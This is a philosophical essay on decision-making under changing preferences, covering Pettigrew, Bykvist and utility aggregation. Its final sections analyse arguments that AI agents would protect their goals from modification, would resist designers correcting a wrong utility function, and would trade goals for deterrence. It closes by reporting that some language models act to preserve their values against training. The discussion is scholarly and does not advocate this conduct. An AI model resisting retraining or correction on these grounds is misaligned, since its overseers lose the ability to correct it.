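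Choosing by one's present ranking works well for tastes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety for an extra £50 now. Erik loves rollercoasters but will probably hate them by then. He can turn down the offer on the basis of his present ranking, because he wants to ride rollercoasters only while he enjoys them. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes such attitudes as conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was married. Ideals are not conditional in this way. A person who wants to be honest in later life wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then. The nobleman's socialism is an ideal of this kind, so his present ranking gives his later preference no weight.

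Pettigrew replies that the present ranking often covers less than the argument assumes. He distinguishes local utilities, which measure what a self values at a given time, from the utilities a person should use to make decisions. The woman's 4 and 7 are local utilities that reflect how she now feels about friends and family. She may have no settled view about how much weight to give the values she would have as a parent.

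Following the present ranking at each moment can also leave someone with an outcome that he dislikes both before and after. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of someone deciding at one o'clock whether to go on social media. He would most like to spend five minutes online, and would rather spend none than thirty. Once he has logged on, he will want to stay for thirty. If he does what he prefers at each moment, he logs on, stays for half an hour and then wishes he hadn't. If he predicts this, he will not log on, which is only his second choice. In effect he has to treat his later self as another person whose behaviour he can foresee. Most people side with the one o'clock self, perhaps because the temptation passes so quickly, whereas the woman's preference for parenthood might last for forty years.

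Deferring to the later ranking does not work either, because that ranking can depend on the choice. Bykvist describes a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. He cannot use his later preferences to decide, since either choice would satisfy them. A bachelor who would become a perfectionist about marriage would prefer to be single if he married and to be married if he stayed single, so neither choice would satisfy his later preferences.

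Even a clear later ranking may be a poor basis for choosing now because of how it arises. Pettigrew gives the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and a child she conceives in three months will not. If she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. That love will be real, but it is a poor reason not to wait.

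### One utility behind every self

Someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety may want the same thing at both ages, physical pleasure, and only her body has changed. Stigler and Becker explained changes of taste in this way, and Pettigrew asks whether the explanation can also cover changes of value. Pettigrew accepts it for rollercoasters and for his brother, who used to refuse to learn to like broccoli because he hated it and would then eat it.

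It is harder to find something that the woman wants both before and after she adopts. The most natural candidate is a very general desire to get, at every moment, what she prefers at that moment. She would then value a whole life by adding up how well each moment satisfies the preferences she has at the time. Leaving aside the short time before the adoption, parenthood scores 9 at each moment and childlessness 7, so she should adopt.

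One of Pettigrew's two objections to this method uses the example of Chinara, who wants very much to have written a novel but takes no pleasure in writing. She knows that once she has finished, she will no longer care much about the achievement. She never gets what she prefers at the time, so the method gives her no reason to write the book. But it seems rational for her to work towards something she values, even if she will value it less by the time she has it.

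His other objection concerns Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work, and conservation suits her fairly well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but officers tend to adopt the values of the force, and the job would eventually suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. The moment-by-moment method therefore requires her to join the police, no matter how much her values would have to change or how small the gain. But someone who would give up her values whenever others were easier to satisfy hardly seems to hold them as values at all.

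Ullmann-Margalit came close to a different answer, that a person should ask which utilities she would like to have. If the woman wishes she cared more about family, she has a reason to adopt that is not in the table. But this wish may change along with her other preferences. Before adopting, she may be glad that she puts her friends first, and afterwards she may be glad that she does not. She would then have to choose between two rankings of her possible selves.

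### One correct utility

The selves might also disagree because at least one of them is wrong. If every outcome has an objectively correct utility, a person's own utility for an outcome x can be her estimate of it:

U(x) = Σ P(V is correct) × V(x),

where the sum runs over the utility functions V that she thinks might be correct. A change in values is then a change in belief, and she can ask which self has the better evidence.

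Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She is equally confident in two utility functions. One gives a soldier's life 9 and the other gives it 1, while both give civilian life 5. Her estimate for the army is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so she is indifferent. She knows that by thirty she will be 90 per cent confident in one of the two functions, and she thinks either is equally likely. If she comes to admire soldiering, her estimate will be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she comes to disapprove, it will be 1.8. These average to 5, her present estimate, so it makes no difference whether she decides with her present utilities or with the average of those she may have later.

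Pettigrew proves that this holds whenever a person's beliefs satisfy van Fraassen's reflection principle and she thinks the state of the world has no bearing on which utility function is correct. But the woman violates the principle, because she expects her utilities to move towards parenthood. Many new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. If she thinks they are right, she should already have raised her estimate of parenthood's value. If she thinks parenthood distorts people's judgment, she can ignore her later opinion, just as someone who has eaten magic mushrooms can ignore the belief he will have in ten minutes that he is floating in outer space.

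On this view, she can decide once she knows whether parents learn something or merely change. However, the view requires far more than some values being mistaken. It requires one correct number for the value of time with friends and another for time with a child, both exact enough to settle every choice between them. If two ways of weighing friends against family were equally correct, she could move from one to the other without being mistaken before or after, and even better evidence would not help her decide which self to follow. Pettigrew rejects the view for this reason, as an extreme and implausible form of objectivism.

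### Combining the selves' utilities

Pettigrew, who writes that he has struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt, proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The utility she uses for an outcome x is a weighted average of theirs,

U*(x) = w₁ × U₁(x) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(x),

where the weights add up to 1. She combines these utilities with her present probabilities and maximises expected utility as usual.

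In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding utilities in this way. Suppose a group's ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that his theorem does not determine the weights.

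If the two selves in the table have equal weight, parenthood scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and childlessness scores (7 + 3)/2 = 5. The woman should then adopt, because as a parent she would prefer parenthood by 6 points, while she now prefers childlessness by only 3. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, parenthood scores 9 − 5w and childlessness scores 3 + 4w, so childlessness scores higher only if w is greater than 2/3.

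These figures include the parent self's 3 for childlessness, but that self will never exist if the woman stays childless. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew's average for an outcome includes only the selves who would exist if it came about. Parenthood still gets 6.5, because both the present self and the parent self would exist. Childlessness now gets (7 + 7)/2 = 7, because the present self and the later childless self both give it 7. No self's preferences have changed, but the woman should now stay childless whenever her present self has a weight of more than 2/5, as it does here.

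### Whether unlived lives count

Krister Bykvist argues for leaving out selves who would never exist. Suppose a woman would rate lives A and B both at −20 if she led A, and both at 20 if she led B. If we add up her possible attitudes to each life, both total 0. But B is clearly better for her, because she would detest A while leading it and love B while leading it. Bykvist holds that the loathing she would have felt for B in a life she never led is irrelevant to how good B is.

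In another of Bykvist's cases, the woman would rate A at 0 and B at −2 if she led A, and would rate A at 8 and B at 6 if she led B. She would prefer A whichever life she led. But she would feel little about A while leading it, and would be glad of B while leading that. It seems that B would be good for her and A would not, in which case A can't be better for her. Bykvist therefore rejects the idea that a person's preferences between two lives decide which is better for her. That idea can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose a woman would rank Z above X and X above Y if she led X, X above Y and Y above Z if she led Y, and Y above Z and Z above X if she led Z. Each ranking is transitive, but for any two of the lives, she would prefer the same one whichever of the two she led. The idea therefore implies that X is better for her than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X.

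His own rule is to compare how much a person would favour each life while leading it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, applies the same idea to prudence. By this rule, adopting is better for the woman in the table, because she would rate parenthood 9 as a parent and childlessness only 7 if she stayed childless.

Bykvist, like Pettigrew in his later formulation, ignores the parent self's 3, but he reaches the opposite verdict because he also ignores the present self's 4. His arguments do not clearly support ignoring the 4. To keep his model simple, he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. But the present self will have existed whether or not the woman adopts, so she is not someone who might have existed in another life. The question is whether her view of parenthood still counts after she becomes a parent and no longer holds it.

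If the question is only what will be good for the woman, her old view plausibly stops counting. But people value things other than their own good. The nobleman may well have a more comfortable middle age if he keeps his estates, and he might be very glad that he did. He does not sign the document for the sake of his own well-being, so a theory of well-being cannot settle whether he should sign it. Even when only well-being is at issue, Bykvist's rule seems to give later contentment too much weight, since it would require Aneri to join the police for a slightly better fit with values she does not yet have.

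### Putting the selves on one scale

All the calculations so far assume that a point of utility means the same for each self. But multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by three doesn't change the ranking of lotteries it represents. If we do this for the present self, parenthood gets 12 and childlessness 21. With both selves counting equally for both lives, the averages are (12 + 9)/2 = 10.5 for parenthood and (21 + 3)/2 = 12 for childlessness. This reverses the verdict, although neither self's ranking of outcomes or lotteries has changed.

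The choice of zero can also matter. If we add 2 to both of the parent self's utilities, making them 11 and 5, and both selves count for both lives, each life gains one point and the order stays the same. But if only the selves who would exist in a life count towards its score, parenthood rises from 6.5 to 7.5 and overtakes childlessness, which stays at 7. Anyone who lets different selves judge different lives therefore has to fix a common zero as well as a common unit. Bykvist has a natural zero, which is a life that a person neither favours nor disfavours while leading it. He still needs a common unit to compare 9 with 7, but not to compare a life she would love with one she would hate.

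If two outcomes were each worth the same to both selves, they would fix a common scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. The two outcomes might be a week of severe toothache and a good night's sleep. If both selves have to give the toothache 0 and the sleep 1, we can no longer triple one self's numbers and leave the other's alone. But someone must already compare the selves to judge that a night's sleep is worth the same to a tired parent as to the woman now.

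Peitler and Schlag avoid such judgments by scaling each party's utilities so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. They derive this method from axioms for combining the preferences of several people, and also apply it to one person whose preferences conflict over time. The present self then gives childlessness 1 and parenthood 0, while the parent gives the reverse. The totals are equal, so the woman should be indifferent. This happens whenever two selves disagree about two options, even if one preference is mild and the other passionate.

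The woman can do better by scaling the utilities over a wider range of outcomes, including some that are not available to her. Peitler and Schlag defend this with an example about five children. Four prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth will die of an illness under x and be cured under y. The four preferences look trivial only when we compare them with how each of those children would feel about dying.

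For the woman, we might include a lonely life with neither child nor friends, which both selves rate at 1 on the original scales. The present self's utilities run from 1 to 7, so parenthood at 4 is halfway up and becomes 0.5. The parent's run from 1 to 9, so childlessness at 3 becomes 0.25. Parenthood then totals 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and childlessness 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. (Peitler and Schlag's theorems require at least eight possible outcomes for two parties, but three are enough to show how the scaling works.) If we also include adopting a child who dies, which the present self rates at 1 and the parent at −51, the parent's range grows to 60 points, and childlessness, 54 points from the bottom, becomes 0.9. The totals are now 1.5 for parenthood and 1.9 for childlessness. The parent prefers parenthood as strongly as before, but her preference counts for much less because the added outcome is so bad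 for her, which seems a poor reason to give her less say.

### The risk of transformation itself

Pettigrew assigns the utilities in each row using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which compares guaranteed outcomes with lotteries. Randell objects that this method leaves out part of what people value in a transformation.

Randell argues that teaching is like mountaineering. Climbers do not want to fall, but they value having faced the danger, and climbing Everest with no possibility of failure would be a different and lesser experience. Similarly, a new teacher risks giving up on their students, as some colleagues have, and can later be proud of having resisted. Measuring the utility of an outcome means treating it as certain, which removes the risk and the value of having faced it. The method assumes that a chance has no value beyond that of the thing it is a chance of, and Randell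 follows Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley in rejecting this. People can enjoy winning a lottery with a worthless prize simply because they were unlikely to win.

A theorist could reply by including the risk in the outcome, as Broome included regret in his answer to Allais. The climber would then consider "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell answers that if success is certain, the climb is no longer dangerous in the relevant way, and that a theorist who adds the danger to the description has already admitted that chances matter in themselves. The climber can perhaps still form an attitude to this outcome, much as Savage's agents have to rank acts that no one could perform. But her answers about such impossible prospects may not measure what she values in a real climb. Lara Buchak's theory, in which agents have a separate attitude to risk, doesn't help, since it also excludes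 risk when measuring the utility of outcomes.

Randell accepts that some transformations involve little risk, such as marrying someone after many years together, and that some risks only make an experience worse. No parent is glad that her child might come to harm. The woman's utility for parenthood could therefore be too high or too low. When only the selves who would exist are counted, childlessness leads by 7 to 6.5, but if her present self values the leap into an unknown life at a little over one point, parenthood comes out ahead. Combining the selves' utilities does not remove the problem, because any error in them carries over into the weighted average.

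### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires little more of the weights than that they add up to 1, but that some choices of weights are more reasonable than others. A person may give more weight to selves who share her present memories and values. Doing so protects her from abandoning her commitments whenever other values would be easier to satisfy. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the philosophy blog Open for Debate, he also describes something like a moral duty to one's other selves. Future selves have a claim because they will live with the decision, and past selves have one if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

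In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Susanne Burri doubts that Pettigrew's theory gives people much guidance. She considers his example of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Once retired, Fernando will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. He resembles his present self more than his retired self, so he can reasonably give his present self more weight and make the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to pay for the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew can add this consideration to his theory, but he could add almost any other, and the theory would then support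 whatever Fernanda decides on other grounds. Burri still recommends the book because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better.

Equal weights would at least be impartial. One of Peitler and Schlag's axioms is anonymity, which requires that the combined ranking stay the same if two members of the group exchange preferences. This is an obvious requirement for someone choosing for five children, but less obvious for a person choosing for herself, because one of the selves is making the choice and the number of selves is unclear. If the woman spends five years as she is now and forty as a parent, a theorist could count two selves, or forty-five, one for each year. Her present preferences would have a weight of 1/2 on the first count and 1/9 on the second.

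If each self may favour itself, the original disagreement about what to do returns, even though each gives the other some weight. Suppose the woman's present self gives her own scores three quarters of the weight and the parent's scores one quarter, for both lives. Parenthood gets 5.25 and childlessness 6, so she stays childless. If she had adopted, the parent would have given her own scores three quarters of the weight. Parenthood would then have got 7.75 and childlessness 4, so she would have judged adopting the better choice.

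### A person's own values or a settlement

The combined ranking can favour an option that none of the selves would choose. Suppose the woman could also foster children at weekends, which her present self values at 6.5 and the parent at 7. With equal weights and both selves counting throughout, fostering scores 6.75 and ranks first, ahead of parenthood at 6.5. Her present self would rather be childless, and the parent would rather be a full-time mother. Fostering is a compromise that two people might reach if they had to share one life.

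A person can also compromise between values she holds at the same time. Someone who cares about both money and music may choose a job that is best for neither, and how much of one she would give up for the other is part of what she values. But no self in the table holds both rows at once. If the woman thinks that the parent deserves half the say, her weights express something she now values, and the combined ranking is her own present ranking with that concern included. If she gives the parent half the say only because she owes it to the parent, as she might owe something to a neighbour, the calculation is the same, but she has accepted a settlement.

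Pettigrew leans towards the settlement when he calls a person a "corporate entity" and compares her choices to those of a citizen who votes against her own interests for the sake of others. In *Prudence* (1980), Phillip Bricker instead holds that prudence belongs first of all to a person's life as a whole, and that a prudent person's acts best coordinate and satisfy her past, present and future desires. The weights are then meant to serve the good of a single subject. But Bricker adds that to apply his theory when she acts, she would need to know an extraordinary amount about her life, including the lives she might have led. She may never, at any time in her life, hold the ranking that belongs to her life as a whole.

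It matters to the nobleman's wife which description is right. If she made her promise to a person whose values cover his whole life, the middle-aged man is also that person and can tell her he has changed his mind. If the younger and middle-aged men are partners in a settlement, the middle-aged man is asking her to break its terms for his own benefit after the younger man has gone.

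## Whether an agent would protect its present ranking

The young nobleman signs his document because he expects to lose his ideals. Suppose he could instead take a pill that would keep him a socialist for life. He would have much the same reason to take it, since he will not try to get the land back if he still wants the peasants to have it.

Two writers on artificial intelligence have argued that almost any agent has a reason to protect its present ranking. Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, which correspond to final preferences, because it is more likely to act on them in the future if it still has them. The argument is an example of instrumental convergence,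 which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains as the claim that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of others.

### The argument for keeping one's goals

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone tries to make it want to play checkers too, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. Suppose that each day the robot can play either ten games of chess, or six of chess and six of checkers. It now plays ten games of chess. If it valued both games equally, it would choose the second option because it could play twelve games instead of ten. Its present utility function counts only chess, so it assigns the second option a value of 6, compared with 10 for the first.

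In general, let U be an agent's present utility function and V one that it might adopt. Let a(U) be the option with the highest expected U, and a(V) the option with the highest expected V. Both come from the same set of options, so

E[U(a(V))] ≤ E[U(a(U))].

An agent that maximises V therefore never scores higher on U than one that maximises U. It may score equally well if the two functions rank the same options highest. But if V might lead it to choose something that U ranks lower, the agent has a reason to keep U. Bostrom applies this argument only to final goals. The robot may want to visit a chess club because it expects to find opponents there, and it loses nothing by dropping that goal when the club closes.

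The inequality depends on the agent having the same options, beliefs and competence whichever function it maximises. U must also not depend directly on the agent's own preferences, so that a change in them affects the value of U only through what the agent then does.

Even if all of this holds, protecting U may not be worthwhile. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to seek it because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent likewise has to weigh the benefit of keeping its goals against whatever it would give up to protect them.

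### Changing preferences to change what others do

An agent's options may depend on its preferences because other people respond to those preferences. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka described a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would harm innocent people and do no good.

Suppose the defender gives peace a utility of 10, an attack without retaliation 3, and an attack with retaliation 1. Her neighbour can tell what she prefers, and will attack only if he expects no retaliation. With her present preferences she would not retaliate, so he attacks and she gets 3. If she came to prefer retaliation, he would leave her alone and she would get 10. The inequality still holds once an attack has happened, because she would then choose the outcome worth 1 over the outcome worth 3. But her new preference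 makes the attack less likely. If there is a chance p that he attacks anyway, the change is worth

10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 10 − 9p,

which is more than 3 whenever p is less than 7/9.

MacIntosh (1992) defends revising one's preferences in such cases. People usually justify preferring something by its properties or its consequences. MacIntosh argues that someone can also be justified in preferring a thing because having that preference would help satisfy the preferences she already has.

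The defender's new preference for retaliation must be final rather than derived, even though she acquires it for the sake of peace. If she wanted to retaliate only as a means to peace, she would stop wanting to once an attack had come, and a neighbour who understood this would not be deterred.

MacIntosh considers the objection that this makes valuing a thing unresponsive to its properties. Retaliation is as pointless as before, so if a preference is a judgement of how good something is, the defender will misjudge it. This may be a good reason to call her new preference mistaken, but it does not show that keeping her old preferences would satisfy them better.

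She may be able to deter the neighbour without changing her preferences. She could build a device that retaliates automatically, much as the nobleman's document gives away his land. Or she could be a "resolute chooser", someone who adopts the best plan at the outset and sticks to it even when another act would later serve her better. Gallow points out that an agent able to bind its later self will behave like a resolute chooser. So an agent needs new preferences for deterrence only if it chooses afresh at each stage and cannot bind itself.

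Omohundro accepts the deterrence case as an exception to his own argument. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show the changed function to its opponents. Bostrom describes a cooperative version, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will make deals with it.

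An agent may also accept a change to its goals as part of a deal with others. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. If the chess robot's owners will switch it off unless it accepts the checkers modification, it should accept, since six games of chess a day are better than none.

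Sometimes the act that serves a goal also changes it. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want only to press the left one. To protect its original goal, the agent would have to avoid the left button, so it would never act on that goal.

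### Better beliefs, greater competence and lower costs

A change in preferences may come with better information or new abilities. A student who cares only about money may go to medical school even though she expects it to make her care about patients, because she will earn more with what she learns there. Similarly, suppose the chess robot's new software finds opponents so quickly that the robot can play fifteen games of chess and fifteen of checkers a day. Its present utility function ranks this above ten games of chess. The robot would do better still with the new software and its old goal, so it should refuse the new goal if it can get the software separately. (Value refinement is a gentler reason for an agent to revise its utilities.)

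Bostrom adds that an agent may do better if it forgets part of its utility function. Suppose a delivery robot stores detailed utilities for antique clocks, and searching through them slows it down enough to lose 0.01 units of utility a day. Each day there is a one in a thousand chance that it will have to choose between clocks, in which case the stored information would gain it 5 units. That averages only 0.005 units a day, so the robot should delete the information. Omohundro mentions the same exception but thinks it is unlikely to matter much.

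### Agents that care what they prefer

The assumption that U does not depend on the agent's preferences fails for anyone with second-order preferences, such as a man who wants to become compassionate. Omohundro's own example is a deliberately artificial agent whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero. The best thing it can do is overwrite that function with zero.

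Bostrom also discusses prospective parents who expect to value a child for its own sake but do not particularly value that child yet. Such a person may have a final preference for becoming someone who cares about another in this way. Or he may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and accept that his values must change as part of this. But the woman in the earlier adoption example gives parenthood 4 and childlessness 7. If those numbers already include everything she thinks about becoming a parent, she has no such reason to accept the change.

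Gallow asks whether an agent would still tend to preserve its desires if it might care about them in any way at all. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, including desires about which desires to have. It can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them, in which case it will certainly choose a. It therefore compares three outcomes:

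- keeping its desires and getting a
- keeping its desires and getting b
- changing its desires and getting a

If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The agent will keep its desires if either of the first two is highest, so it has a 2/3 chance of keeping them.

The bias towards keeping desires arises because an agent that keeps them can still choose whichever of a and b it prefers, while a changed agent will always choose a. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but he cannot say how strong the tendency is overall because he has no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He finds no comparable general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

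### Judging the future by present utility

The argument so far assumes that the agent judges a future in which it has a different utility function by its present one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if it does not. In the paper's model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these up, discounting each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. It can also replace its own utility function at each step. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

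- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent evaluates the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as though it could not change itself.
- A realistic agent evaluates the future by its present utility function and predicts correctly how a changed version of itself would act.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It receives rewards for legal moves and for winning, but a bug also lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and playing chess normally earns an average of 0.3 per step, for a discounted total of 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 3. The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from doing so. The realistic agent foresees that its later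 self would then have no reason to play well. If that self would earn only 0.05 per step in chess rewards, the total is 0.5, which is less than 3, so the realistic agent doesn't type the command. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing good chess either way, so it is indifferent and might type the command by accident.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts by acting optimally, it will continue to act optimally by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches, whatever changes it makes to itself. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) only that one optimal way of acting involves no self-modification. The newer theorem covers every optimal way of acting, including cases in which the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

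The theorem makes Omohundro's conclusion precise, but only for agents built to evaluate the future in this way. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. The same design also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to replace it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what they wanted, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

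Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and does something else on the second day. According to Southan and colleagues, she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

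Their conclusion fits the wide-scope interpretation of instrumental rationality, a common reading described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*. On this interpretation, a person who is not taking the means she believes necessary to her end can become coherent either by taking them or by dropping the end.

A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping that goal is necessary to get one. Southan replies that she could evaluate the future by her present goal and still consider the goal's failure irrelevant in a future where she no longer has it.

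Who is right depends on what Marian's goal is. Erik wants to ride rollercoasters only while he enjoys them, and if Marian's goal is similarly conditional, she loses nothing by giving it up. But if she ranks a blue wall above an unfinished one regardless of what she will want tomorrow, she acts against that ranking by leaving the button alone. Omohundro and Bostrom's preservation argument needs goals that are unconditional in this way. Southan and colleagues are right that a final goal can be conditional, so the argument requires more than a final goal and the ability to choose means. Southan and colleagues claim only that an AI system would not be instrumentally irrational if it abandoned its goals, not that AI systems will do so.

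### A fixed rule that produces a changing ranking

An agent's ranking can change even if the agent never modifies itself. Suppose an agent counts a reward it receives today at full value and any later reward at half, however long the delay. On day 0, it compares a reward of 10 on day 10 with a reward of 15 on day 11. It values these at 5 and 7.5, so it prefers the 15. On day 10, the reward of 10 is immediate and worth 10, while the 15 is still a day away and worth 7.5, so the agent now prefers the 10.

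The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1955. They cannot happen if the agent discounts exponentially, which means reducing the value of a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay. If the agent takes off a tenth per day, the 15 is worth 13.5/10 = 1.35 times as much as the 10, both on day 0 and on day 10, because the ten days before day 10 reduce both values by the same proportion. According to Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023), Strotz showed that any other way of discounting produces a reversal for some pair of options.

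The agent's ranking of "10 on day 10" and "15 on day 11" has reversed, although it has learned nothing and still follows the same rule. A theorist could still describe its preferences as fixed by calling the outcomes "a reward now" and "a reward later", but the agent can lose by the reversal. If it chooses the 15 on day 0 and then gives up 1 on day 10 to swap it for the 10, it ends up with 9 instead of the 10 it could have chosen at the start.

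Strotz described two ways for an agent to deal with this. The first is precommitment, in which the agent restricts its later choices. On day 0, the agent values getting the 15 at 2.5 more than getting the 10, so it should be willing to pay up to 2.5 immediately to make the later swap impossible.

The second is consistent planning, in which the agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. Suppose it can take 6 on day 0 or wait for the choice on day 10. Waiting would be worth 7.5 on day 0 if the agent went on to choose the 15. But it will choose the 10, which is worth only 5 on day 0, so a consistent planner takes the 6. If it could bind itself to the 15 by paying less than 1.5, it would do that instead.

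On day 0, then, the agent would like to protect its present ranking, and it could do so by replacing its own rule. If it reprogrammed itself to compare the two rewards on day 10 as it does on day 0, it would wait for the 15. Its rule is therefore stable but not self-endorsing. But on day 10 the agent has an equally good reason to protect the opposite ranking, and would give up as much as 2.5 to escape a commitment made on day 0. The goal-preservation argument supports whichever ranking the agent has at the time, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

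### Decision theories that recommend themselves

Pettigrew proposes a similar test for decision theories. Someone who follows a theory can use it to decide which theory to follow. He calls a theory self-recommending if it permits choosing that same theory, and self-undermining if it does not.

Pettigrew's test is meant to improve on money pumps and similar arguments. One such argument is against Maximin, the theory that one should choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose a woman can have 1 for certain, or 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. Maximin requires her to take the 1. She then has a choice between another 1 for certain and an option that gives 3 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does, and Maximin again requires the 1. She ends up with 2, although taking the other option both times would have given her 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew objects that this shows only that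 Maximin does badly with one pair of choices, and that it might do well enough elsewhere to make up for this. To find out, we have to weigh its performance in some situations against its performance in others. A decision theory tells us how to do that, so the fairest way to judge a theory is by its own standards.

He also argues more directly that a correct theory cannot be self-undermining. If it were, it would correctly classify its own use as irrational. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that is always right about what is rational.

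Pettigrew finds that Savage's version of expected utility theory passes, for a reason that resembles the inequality above. In each decision, the theory selects an option with at least as much expected utility as the option any other theory would select. Someone who does not yet know which decision she will face therefore cannot expect another theory to do better, provided that the kind of decision tells her nothing about the state of the world. Buchak's risk-sensitive theory is self-undermining, as are nearly all the theories Pettigrew considers for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability function. Among theories for agents who have no probabilities, many pass.

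Passing Pettigrew's test proves little by itself, because a theory that permits every option also permits its own use. It is more serious for a theory to fail, even apart from losses over time. Some philosophers think a series of choices that loses money isn't irrational if a different self makes each choice. That defence doesn't help a theory that fails Pettigrew's test, because the test involves only one decision.

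The test holds the agent's utilities fixed, so it concerns how she pursues her goals rather than whether she would keep them. It also measures a theory's usefulness only by the options the theory selects. The defender's neighbour reacts to how she would decide, before she has decided. With such a neighbour, even an expected utility maximiser may expect to do better by becoming a different kind of agent.

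### Whether an advanced AI would have fixed goals

All of this concerns agents that have a ranking to protect. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be such an agent. These writers often assume that an AGI would have a single final goal, that nothing in its own workings would ever change that goal, and that it would use all its other abilities to serve it. Humans are intelligent and do not seem to work this way.

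Omohundro had already argued that a self-improving AI would try to keep its goals fixed. Others can exploit an agent with circular preferences through a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it poorer. Competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals are already exploiting, but a self-improving AI would look for every weakness it might have. Omohundro concluded that it would come to behave as if it maximised expected utility, and that it would write down its utility function clearly so that later versions of itself would serve the same goals.

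This reasoning works better against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones, because an agent that leaves some options unranked can still avoid such losses by remembering what it has turned down. And an agent can have a consistent ranking on Monday and a different consistent ranking on Friday. To show that a consistent agent will keep its ranking, Omohundro also needs the goal-preservation argument, which assumes that the agent judges what happens on Friday by Monday's utility function.

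Gallow raises more basic doubts before setting them aside. He asks why a machine that plays chess or directs air traffic must want anything. If it does want something, he adds, its developers seem more likely to have given it a desire to do the task they trained it for than some random desire.

The critic in the discussion of the timing problem gives a different reason to expect lasting goals. He thinks developers are likely to build AI systems that evaluate the future by their present values, because people roughly do this, today's systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies on further assumptions about what AI will be like, whereas instrumental convergence was supposed to apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Researchers have reported that some trained language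 models act to preserve their values when they expect training to change them, which supports the critic's prediction for such systems.

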